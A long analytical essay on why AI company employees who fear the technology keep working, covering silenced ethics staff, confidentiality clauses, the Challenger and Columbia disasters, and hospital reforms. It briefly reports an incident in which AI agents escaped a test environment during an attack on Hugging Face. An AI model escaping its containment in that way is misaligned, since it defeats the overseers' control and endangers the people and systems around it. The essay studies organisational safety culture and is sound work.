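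Learning what others think can therefore change behaviour within months, even if nobody's opinion changes. A Saudi husband could act on this information by himself, but an employee who learns that most colleagues want a slower schedule still has to persuade a manager. The information also helps only if most people privately want the change. If a survey at an AI company found that few people wanted to slow down, those who did might become quieter.

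### Responsibility without authority

Employees whose job is to raise concerns can also lack the authority to act on them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The ethics workers' colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics workers, like the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, could seldom require a change before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

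So they relied on persuasion. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Another tried to find out who had the most influence on each team before presenting results. Reorganisations often undid this work. An intern had three bosses in three months, and with each change people lost contacts they had spent time building.

Ali and colleagues argue that this arrangement moves the risk of objecting from the company to the individual. Without a compulsory review, an ethics worker who found a problem had to appeal to senior people and might look like an obstacle. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who often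 felt most obliged to speak.

Like Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, these are now dated, and they mostly concerned bias and fairness. The sample may also understate the problem, because many of the more than 150 people the researchers approached declined to take part, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what such workers will say to one another. They watched three teams from two companies, and a group of activists, play a card game about how AI products could go wrong. They then interviewed 15 of the 16 players about discussions in their ordinary work. Several company staff kept to whatever seemed within "scope", which usually meant faults that a technical change could fix. One woman discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group, but raised the loss of jobs to AI with only some of them. Another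 would not talk about the exploitation of workers with managers in the room. But a hierarchy doesn't always silence people. One team played with its manager present, and its members said they spoke freely.

### Equity, confidentiality terms and dismissals

At the frontier AI companies, objecting can also cost an employee a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to disparage it, although he expected the refusal to cost him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality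 agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signers feared were not illegal.

Shares can also discourage people from leaving. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon resigned two months before he would have received his. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money made his warning more credible. A less determined colleague might stay to receive the first shares and then justify staying for the next ones.

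Some contracts kept the older terms until late 2026. On 21 October, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work disclosed a clause that barred them from criticising Google for life. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said he had challenged the clause through a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. Other British staff then found it in their own contracts, and dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. By 3 November, Google had told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and had announced that new contracts would no longer restrict criticism after employment ends. Existing contracts did not change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

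British law already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure, such as one about a danger to health and safety. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban but thought it would still intimidate colleagues. Most people won't hire a lawyer to find out whether they may speak, so a clause can silence them even if a court would refuse to enforce it.

Whether AI companies punish people for raising concerns is harder to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Later that year it dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive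 information outside established company procedures". Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a member of Congress who suspected retaliation. Nobody has disclosed what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether they were giving a warning, breaking a reasonable rule or both.

Since 2024, OpenAI and Google have loosened what they demand of departing employees, under pressure from staff and the press. The dismissals involved current employees, and their colleagues may draw conclusions from them whatever the true reasons were. Morrison and Milliken's example of the missed promotion suggests that an ambiguous case can frighten people almost as much as a clear one.

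### Open discussion and worried executives

Many people at AI companies seem to speak openly. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at frontier companies, who all said that discussions of self-improving AI were regular and encouraged, and more than a thousand employees signed the July letter. In an additional Saudi survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that people who often discussed women working misjudged others' opinions very little, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. There is therefore probably little pluralistic ignorance inside these companies about whether AI is dangerous.

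Silence could play a larger role when the question is what one's own employer should do. An employee can easily say that superintelligence might kill everyone if the chief executive says similar things, but saying that the company should cancel its next training run challenges colleagues who have spent months preparing it. Widder and colleagues' interviewees distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable topics, and the same distinction could well exist here, but the July letter didn't ask its signers what their own company should do.

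Staff do sometimes object to their employer's plans. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that in early 2026 more than 100 Google AI employees asked for limits on military uses of the company's models, and nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees signed an open letter on the same subject. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as the leaders of a revolt within their companies.

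Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff have more power than their job titles suggest. Companies need scarce researchers and fear that these researchers will decide they are working for "the bad guys", so public objections have achieved a lot for the effort involved. OpenAI's retreat over Kokotajlo's shares and Google's over its contracts support this. However, both concessions concerned what former employees may say, and giving way on that is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than postponing a model.

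The worried executives are stronger evidence against the view. Amodei and Pachocki accept the danger, and unlike most of the people who signed the July letter with them, they have a large say in what their companies train. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI halted work on its Astra model after the attack on Hugging Face, so its leaders have the authority to interrupt development, and a lack of power cannot explain why they don't use it more often.

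A defender of the view could answer that investors, customers and rivals constrain even a chief executive. That may be true, but it attributes the executives' conduct to competition. Executives may also believe that their company should continue, in which case nobody is stopping them from acting on their beliefs.

Wiblin gives a reason to doubt that worried leaders want others to be able to stop them. He criticises Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could seek to halt a model's training, and would have to prove to a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Some limits on such a power are reasonable, since an official could misuse it to punish a company or help a competitor. But under these terms the decision to stop would in practice stay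 mostly with the companies, and an employee who thought their leaders were wrong would find it hard to get the government to overrule those leaders.

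## The view that danger comes to seem normal by small steps

On this view, an employee with the power to stop a project never seems to find the right moment to use it, because the danger grows in small steps and each step resembles the previous one, which did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She was studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

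In Vaughan's account, NASA repeated the same sequence for years. Engineers found and analysed damage that the shuttle's design did not allow for, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back safely. When engineers next found damage, they compared it with what NASA had already accepted rather than with the original design. The amount of damage that counted as normal could therefore keep growing, although nobody ever proposed a lower standard.

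### The record of O-ring damage

The shuttle's two boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Each joint had a primary and a backup ring, and the designers did not expect hot gas to damage either. This table follows the history in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

| Date | Signal of danger | Official response |
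|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Tests show that the joints open under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre call the design unacceptable. | The contractor, Morton Thiokol, doubts that this matters, and NASA keeps the design. |
| November 1981 | Gas erodes a primary ring on the second flight. | Nobody reports it to the top-level review before the next flight. |
| 1982 | More tests persuade Marshall's managers that the backup ring may not work once a joint has opened. | NASA stops listing the joint as having a backup, then waives its rule requiring one. |
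| February 1984 | Gas erodes rings in two joints on one flight. | NASA approves the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". |
| April 1985 | Gas gets past a primary ring and erodes the backup. | NASA places a formal constraint on later launches, and its booster manager waives it six times in a row. |

Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage still held. NASA treated the 0.005-inch difference as a safety margin.

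Damage also became more common. The commission's records show erosion on one of the first nine flights and on 11 of the next 15. A pre-launch safety check may have been part of the reason. Technicians pumped air into the joints to test for leaks, and in 1984 NASA at least doubled the usual pressure. Engineers at both organisations concluded that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. Managers at Marshall still saw the high-pressure test as a reason to believe that flying with erosion was safe.

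### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had got past primary O-rings on that flight. Thiokol's engineers in Utah warned about the cold, and that evening they joined a telephone conference with NASA.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal the joint too slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. When NASA staff asked him to quantify the concern, he could not, because he still lacked the data he had been trying to get since October. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

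George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a 75°F launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. One told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

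Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, said that Boisjoly could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of them held.

Boisjoly, the engineer who fought hardest against this launch, had come to accept earlier flights with a joint that violated its design. He testified that his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions was tests showing that the backup ring could seal in the first moments after ignition. He objected to this launch because the forecast conditions went beyond anything NASA had tried.

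The teleconference is weaker evidence for gradual drift than the years before it, because several other things went wrong that night. The engineers had no vote, and when a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, none of them spoke. The most senior managers did not know about the constraint or its six waivers, and the commission thought those managers would probably have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts.

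### Whether the managers knowingly gambled

A simpler explanation is that managers knew they were risking lives and decided that keeping to the schedule was worth it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's theory to AI companies, calls this the "amoral calculator" model. Early accounts of Challenger often gave this explanation. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, criticises them for treating the events as "quasi-crimes". Feynman compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette.

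Vaughan disagreed, writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). A Russian roulette player knows that the next shot may kill, but engineers and managers at NASA had concluded from their analyses and from each safe return that the O-rings would hold.

Her best evidence is that when engineers found other faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, NASA halted flights until they had fixed them, sometimes for months. Managers who valued the schedule above lives would have been reluctant to do that.

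The schedule still mattered, because ambiguous faults did not get the time and money that obvious ones did. A manager could let the schedule determine which doubts got investigated, without consciously trading lives for launch dates. Harsher penalties might deter a manager who knows the risk, but would do little to change one who sincerely thinks the shuttle is safe.

### Columbia and the reforms that weakened

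NASA spent 32 months redesigning the joint and reorganising itself before it flew the shuttle again in September 1988. Richard Truly, the official in charge of space flight, said that NASA would always have to treat the shuttle as a research and test programme. The agency promised that safety would take priority over the schedule.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), concluded that NASA had come to accept foam strikes in the same way as it had accepted O-ring erosion.

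The space shuttle's design rules prohibited its fuel tank from shedding foam debris. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA replaced more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty approving the launch if they had expected this damage. But the shuttle had returned safely, and NASA came to treat tile damage as a maintenance issue. When a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off in 1983, NASA classified the loss as an anomaly, which it had to resolve before the next launch. Managers closed the case after technicians repaired the tiles, although nobody had stopped the foam from coming off.

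In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster. The specialists who reviewed the launch photographs recommended classifying this as an anomaly too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers refused, for the first time after a known loss of foam from that area, and instead asked for a report on the cause. They set a deadline after the next scheduled launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight as well. Before that next launch, NASA declared the tank "safe to fly with no new concerns and no added risk", according to CBS News' *Shuttle Foam Had History Of Problems*.

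While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the foam strike asked for photographs of the wing. Managers wanted them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures but did not say how. As with Challenger in 1986, the people urging caution had to prove the danger, and the Columbia engineers needed the pictures to do so.

NASA had made many reforms after Challenger. The board's report and Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two accidents, describe what happened to them:

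| Reform after Challenger | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A safety office at headquarters | NASA never gave it direct authority over all safety work, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. Local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. |
| More safety staff | Budget cuts reduced their number again, and contractors took on more of the responsibility. |
| Systems for tracking faults over time | They deteriorated as staff left. The board was surprised by how long NASA took to assemble data on trends. |
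| Treating the shuttle as experimental | NASA stopped calling it operational, but tied its launch dates to the construction of the International Space Station. |
| Admitting more engineers and astronauts to the reviews before each flight | Reviewers still depended on each project's own analysis, and they confirmed its judgement that foam was safe. |
| Separating familiar faults from unfamiliar ones, so that the unfamiliar got more attention | NASA classed foam strikes as familiar, so they got less. |

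Some of this was ordinary backsliding, but Vaughan stresses outside pressure. The Rogers Commission had blamed managers' decisions and NASA's schedule but said little about the White House and Congress, which set the agency's budget. The shuttle programme's budget later lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA kept its ambitious plans. The reforms also made people more confident. After 87 successful missions, many at NASA believed the agency had changed completely, and even after the Columbia accident they saw no parallel with Challenger.

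The Columbia accident is the closest historical match to people accepting a warning and carrying on. NASA's leaders had accepted the general lesson that small, tolerated faults can destroy a shuttle, but the agency did not recognise foam as one of those faults. The investigation board found no series of memos in which engineers raised concerns about foam before Columbia's last flight, whereas engineers had written such memos about the O-rings before the Challenger accident.

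The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent support for her theory, because she worked on its staff, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents. The evidence on how NASA classified the foam strikes is stronger because it comes from the agency's own documents.

After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, NASA still did not have foam loss fully under control. On the next flight, in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off another part of the tank and missed the shuttle. *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005) quotes shuttle manager Wayne Hale as saying, "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss."

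### Four mechanisms applied to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift, drawing on Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They argue that all four are now at work in AI companies, though the evidence for this is uneven.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who want to wait have to justify waiting. AI companies are under such pressure, as the signers of the July letter said. Barkett and colleagues also say that the burden of proof has shifted there, as it did at NASA. Their support for this is mostly theoretical, including Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of a race, so the claim rests on analogy. Establishing it would require records of actual release decisions.

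The pressure does not have to come from a rival. *Organizational Risks* (2023), an earlier essay that draws lessons for AI from Challenger, correctly notes that the accident happened after the space race had largely died down. Even so, both inquiries found intense pressure to keep to the launch schedule. If AI companies agreed to slow down together, each could still have a budget and a release date, and so a reason to treat the next small risk as acceptable.

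False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety, when it can be weak evidence. If every shuttle flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. Each new AI model also differs from the last, so a safe release is even weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

For AI, the paper's most concrete evidence is OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from a test environment. The attack shows that a model can be dangerous before its release, but not that OpenAI's staff had relaxed because earlier models caused no catastrophe. The claim that each uneventful release makes stricter standards harder to argue for is plausible, but it also rests on an analogy with NASA.

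Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of work can keep the people who could stop a problem from seeing how serious it is, even if nobody hides anything. At NASA, everyone knew about the foam, but senior reviewers saw only the conclusion that it was harmless. As evidence from AI companies, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned in public, such as Jan Leike, who left as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, saying that the company put products ahead of safety. These resignations are evidence of a conflict over priorities, but not necessarily of structural secrecy. Leike was an executive, and OpenAI's leaders may have understood his concerns but disagreed, leaving him without the power to change their decision.

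The evidence is strongest for the lack of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Anyone can confirm this from the published policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator. "Erosion" is a slightly odd word for the AI case, though, because frontier AI companies have never had a strong regulator. Giving outside evaluators full access would make oversight more independent.

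### Approving every step

Normalisation of deviance does not fit worried AI staff exactly. NASA's managers thought the O-rings and the foam were safe, whereas many people at AI companies say that their technology could kill everyone. The theory can explain their conduct only if people can keep the general fear while losing the sense that any particular step is the dangerous one.

Danger can easily come to seem normal by small steps, because people who accept the general argument expect AI to become too dangerous at some point but don't know at which model. An employee decides whether to approve a particular training run or release. The model is somewhat more capable than the last one, which caused no catastrophe, and it has passed similar tests. Hubinger can therefore fear extinction within a decade and consider present models low-risk without contradicting himself. A 10% risk over a decade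 could consist of ten releases that each carry about 1%, so nobody would have to approve a 10% risk in a single decision.

Comparing each model only with the previous one also lets risk build up. Suppose a company approves any model that is at most 10% riskier than the one before. After 25 releases that all follow this rule, the risk could be almost 11 times what it was at the start. Because the limit rises with each approval, the company never reaches a point where it has to stop, as it would with a limit fixed in advance.

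The AI industry may also lack a clear standard to deviate from. Shuttle engineers had a written rule that the tank must not shed debris, even if they stopped applying it. Barkett and colleagues point out that in a new industry, common practice becomes the standard. An employee then has no original specification to check against, and may not notice how much the company's practices have changed.

Proponents of this view also concede that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness does not help if the structures that cause drift remain, though they admit that this is hard to verify. NASA's record after the 1986 Challenger disaster gives the argument some support, because the agency had studied its own failure in detail and still repeated it.

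### Selection and hindsight

All of these cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often drift leads to one. Suppose an organisation accepts 100 small faults and two of them later cause accidents. Investigators will find that the organisation had accepted the fault behind each accident. They may conclude that accepting faults is a sign of coming disaster, although the other 98 did no harm. NASA flew every mission with many anomalies, most of which are now forgotten.

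Barkett and colleagues accept this limit. They say their cases establish how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure", and that they chose these cases because only a disaster opens an organisation's records so fully. They also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in each industry. That suggests drift is common. But if it is common and disasters are rare, finding drift at an AI company would be weak evidence that a disaster is near. Vaughan thinks such drift may be more frequent than people imagine, and notes that researchers know less about organisations that reversed it.

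Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. For example, the number of damaged flights alone would not have settled the argument about temperature. In the Rogers Commission's records, all four launches with joints below 65°F had O-ring erosion, compared with eight of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA recovered. But all four cold launches took place after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test, and from then on seven of the 11 warmer launches had erosion as well. Boisjoly was right about the cold, and his strongest evidence was how much soot he had seen after the coldest flight.

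Vaughan's theory already takes much of this into account. She argues that some signals were mixed, because a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur, and others were so frequent that they became routine. The Columbia board also tried to reconstruct what engineers saw at the time, and rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette as possible only in hindsight. This answers the charge of unfairness to NASA's staff, but it also makes the theory harder to use as a warning, since people who are gradually getting used to a danger would see nothing unusual. Vaughan answers that the process takes years, which gives an organisation time to look for trends and bring in outsiders who are not used to its habits.

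Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun" showing drift at AI companies, whose changes could equally reflect learning. They propose comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies, a test that does not require waiting for a disaster. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if they are drifting. By this test, Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to halt development looks like drift, and its decision to withhold Mythos looks like learning. Two decisions are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has yet published the full comparison.

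## Does practice change when beliefs change? Evidence from hospitals and a government agency

Comparing an AI company's successive safety policies could show whether its practice had changed, but not whether its staff's beliefs caused the change. Establishing that requires observing beliefs and conduct separately, which researchers have rarely been able to do at AI companies but have done in hospitals and one government agency. If conduct follows belief, practice in these places should change once enough people are convinced. But if people follow routines whatever they believe, practice should stay the same until someone changes the routines.

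### Clean hands

Hospital staff can carry bacteria between patients on their hands, so guidelines call for hand cleaning before and after touching a patient, among other times. Erasmus (2012), in *Compliance to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Hospital Care*, cites an estimate that better hand hygiene could prevent 15–30% of the infections people catch in healthcare.

*Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines* (Erasmus, Daha and colleagues, 2010) covers 96 studies from industrialised countries. In the typical study, staff cleaned their hands on 40% of the occasions when they should have. The table gives the median rates, and the breakdown by profession comes from Erasmus's thesis.

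| | Overall | Before touching a patient | After touching a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 40% | 21% | 47% |
| Physicians | 32% | 13% | 43% |
| Nurses | 48% | 46% | 53% |

The columns draw on different sets of studies, so they are only roughly comparable, and many of the studies were of poor quality. The true rates may be even lower, because people clean their hands more often when they know someone is watching. *Hand hygiene compliance by direct observation in physicians and nurses* (2022), a review of research since 2010, therefore compared open with covert observation. *Combating Healthcare-Associated Infections in Modern Hospitals*, a review from 2025, notes that many studies still report rates below 50%.

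Physicians cleaned their hands about three times as often after touching a patient as before. Cleaning them beforehand protects the patient, while cleaning them afterwards also protects the physician.

Erasmus and her colleagues interviewed 65 nurses, physicians and medical students at five Dutch hospitals about hand hygiene. All three groups said the main advantage of clean hands was preventing cross-infection, and all admitted that they often broke the guidelines. But when the researchers asked them directly why they cleaned their hands, the most common answers were to protect themselves and to feel clean after a dirty task.

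The physicians were also less convinced than their first answer suggests. They thought there was little good evidence that hand cleaning prevents hospital infections, and one asked for "real data, presentations and reports". Only seven physicians took part, but their doubts are consistent with the low rates in the table. Perhaps many doctors accept the danger in general without believing that their next handshake with a patient will hurt anyone.

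Doubt explains much less about the nurses, who said clean hands mattered for patients but still failed to clean theirs on about half of the occasions when they should have. It also doesn't explain the students, who had been taught the rule recently. They said they copied senior doctors and would fall behind on the ward round if they stopped to clean their hands when nobody else did. Most of the doctors did not see themselves as role models.

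In the 2010 review, a favourable attitude was linked to better compliance in four of ten studies and made no difference in the other six. Knowledge was linked to better compliance in two of five. By contrast, introducing an alcohol hand rub, which is quicker than soap and water, was linked to better compliance in all eight studies that examined it.

This comparison slightly understates the influence of belief. If nearly every nurse in a study agrees that clean hands matter, differences in attitude cannot explain why some clean their hands more than others, even if all of them would stop without that belief. The perfect score for hand rub also slightly overstates the evidence, because the eight studies counted do not include one from the review's own reference list whose title includes "Hand hygiene rates unaffected by installation of dispensers".

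### Teaching the staff or changing the ward

The best-known attempt to raise compliance with hand hygiene was at a teaching hospital in Geneva. Starting in the mid-1990s, the hospital put alcohol rub at the bedside and told staff how well they were doing, and senior managers publicly backed the campaign. *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* (Pittet, Hugonnet and colleagues, 2000) reports the results of seven surveys covering more than 20,000 occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands.

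| | Before or early in the campaign | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 48% (1994) | 66% (1997) |
| Patients with a hospital infection | 16.9% (1994) | 9.9% (1998) |
| Transmissions of MRSA, a resistant bacterium, per 10,000 patient-days | 2.16 | 0.93 |
| Litres of hand rub used per 1,000 patient-days | 3.5 (1993) | 15.4 (1998) |

The whole improvement came from staff using the hand rub, as they washed with soap and water no more often than before. If the campaign had worked mainly by convincing people that clean hands matter, some of them would presumably have washed at the sink more often too, although a newly convinced nurse with a bottle of rub beside the bed would have had little reason to.

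The study had no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in infections. A hospital running such a campaign was probably taking other measures against infection at the same time. The evidence that compliance rose is stronger than the evidence that the campaign reduced infections, because use of hand rub more than quadrupled, and staff are unlikely to have used that much only when an observer was present.

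Doctors had the same bottles but still cleaned their hands poorly. Walling notes in *Tips from Other Journals*, a summary for family doctors, that the improvement was largely limited to nursing staff. So making the practice easier worked for nurses, who already accepted the reason for it, but did much less for doctors, who may have doubted the reason and whose seniority protected them from criticism. Nurses in the Dutch interviews rarely commented on a doctor's hand hygiene, and those who did were mostly older and more experienced.

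The Geneva study combined changes to the ward with attempts to change minds, so it cannot separate their effects, and few other studies can. A review of the literature up to November 2009 by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found only four studies that met its standards, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2016). One of these tested a single teaching session. The updated review, *Interventions to improve hand hygiene compliance in patient care* (Gould, Moralejo and colleagues, 2017), found two studies of education alone and one of moving hand rub closer to where staff needed it. Both approaches seemed to help, but the evidence on education was weak and the benefit of moving the rub was probably small.

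Older research that Erasmus cites suggests that the effects of education fade quickly. Reminders have a modest but lasting effect, and feedback works as long as someone keeps giving it. One study in her review found that more convenient sinks did not improve compliance. Pittet (2000), in *Improving compliance with hand hygiene in hospitals*, called easy access a prerequisite for good hand hygiene, which seems about right. A nurse with no time to reach a sink will not clean her hands, however strongly she believes in doing so, but a convenient sink is not enough to make her use it.

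A small experiment in the thesis had nurses write "if–then" plans, which tie an action to a particular cue, without trying to change their beliefs or the ward. The plans were meant to help because nurses often intend to clean their hands and then don't. Three weeks later, compliance had risen from 9% to 25%. Only ten nurses had complete data and there was no control group, so the size of the effect means little. But the experiment is a reminder that people can fail to do something they believe in, even when it takes almost no effort and nobody is stopping them.

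### Surgeons' working hours

Cleaning one's hands is an individual act. Changing many other practices requires several people to act together, and some of them may prefer things as they are. In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) studied such a reform at two American teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore.

Surgical residents (doctors in training) had traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003, a new rule limited them to 80, partly to protect patients. Both hospitals added a night team a year early to prepare. First-year residents, called interns, were supposed to go home at about seven in the evening and leave unfinished routine work to this team.

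The difficulty arose because the night team consisted largely of more senior residents. Interns had always done the paperwork and routine checks, and a junior surgeon did not ask a senior one for help with these tasks. Many senior residents also thought that patients were safest when one doctor knew everything about them, and that surgeons learned by being there. "This is not shift work," one chief resident protested after an operation was cancelled because the night team had not finished the preparations.

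Kellogg had interviewed the residents before the reform began, so she knew who privately supported it. Support was greater at Bayshore, which made it look like the easier place to change.

| | Advent | Bayshore |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed senior and chief residents who supported the change | 12 of 28 (43%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Interns who stood to benefit | 20 | 23 |
| Interns' weekly hours before the reform | 120 | 120 |
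| Interns' weekly hours a year later | 80 | 100 |

Bayshore also had a higher proportion of women residents, and women tended to be more open to the change. Yet its interns still arrived at four in the morning and left at nine at night. Their hours fell only because they spent fewer nights on call, which required just a new rota. The part of the reform that required interns to hand work to seniors succeeded only at Advent.

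For the first few months, the struggle over the reform was much the same at both hospitals. Senior residents who opposed it gossiped about interns who tried to hand over work, and gave interesting operations to those who stayed late. Some staff surgeons, fully trained doctors whose opinion of a resident decided that resident's career, put less effort into teaching interns who tried to leave. Supporters of the reform met over lunch and in the rooms where residents slept between calls. They swapped stories of defiance, worked out answers to opponents' arguments and persuaded the hospital's directors to restate the rule. When interns tried again to hand over work, some of the night residents "forgot" to do it, and chiefs blamed the interns.

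The residents at Bayshore knew who agreed with them, had the directors' support and were willing to risk a confrontation, so pluralistic ignorance does not explain their failure. Kellogg attributes the difference between Bayshore and Advent to "relational spaces", where supporters of every rank could meet without the defenders of the old practice. A handover needs an intern who dares to ask, a night resident who agrees and a chief who backs both. At Advent, people in all these positions could meet, settle who would do what and get used to treating one another differently, whereas supporters at Bayshore met mostly with others like themselves.

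Two hospitals are a small basis for a theory, and Advent differed in other ways. During the year, it gave one of the night posts to an intern, so some handovers no longer required asking a senior for anything. That change may have mattered as much as the meetings, although the idea for it may have come from the meetings. Kellogg's design avoids a weakness of the research on Challenger and Columbia, because she chose the hospitals before anyone knew which would succeed.

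The directors' support was also weaker than it sounds. Neither hospital made residents fill in time sheets, because the body that accredits training programmes could have asked to see them. Managers therefore avoided collecting the information they needed to tell whether the reform was working, much as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts. Across general surgery programmes more widely, only a third kept interns' hours within the new limit in its first year, according to a study that Kellogg cites.

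### A policy that acquired believers

Advent's reformers had to defeat colleagues who disagreed with them. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), the sociologist András Tilcsik describes a slower process at a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency eventually came to follow a policy it had at first only pretended to follow, and hardly anybody needed to change their mind for this to happen.

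Outside pressure led the agency to adopt a formal method for allocating its budget. Its senior officials had made their careers under the old system and did not believe in the new method. They kept it for show and continued to distribute money at their own discretion.

But even a policy adopted for show needs staff to do the calculations, write the documents and answer outsiders' questions convincingly. The old officials were poorly suited to this work, so the agency hired people with the right training, who tended to believe in the method. At first they had little influence over where the money went. As they became more numerous and moved into more powerful posts, they started to use the method for actual decisions, and practice came to match the policy.

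Turnover alone can change the prevailing opinion at an agency. Suppose an agency has 20 officials, none of whom believes in a policy, and two retire each year. If a believer replaces each of them, half of the officials will believe in the policy after five years and most will after six. Surveys would show a large change in opinion, even though no individual had been persuaded.

This is the best evidence in these cases that belief matters. The formal policy was in place from the start, so adopting it cannot explain why practice changed years later. The result also counts against Brunsson's idea that a gesture makes real change less likely by satisfying critics, because here the gesture created jobs and the people in those jobs took it seriously.

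However, Tilcsik studied only one agency, in a country where much else was changing. Pressure to use the method properly might have grown over the same years, and the old officials' ideas were losing prestige everywhere. Employers can also hire believers without ever giving them authority, as happened to many of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed.

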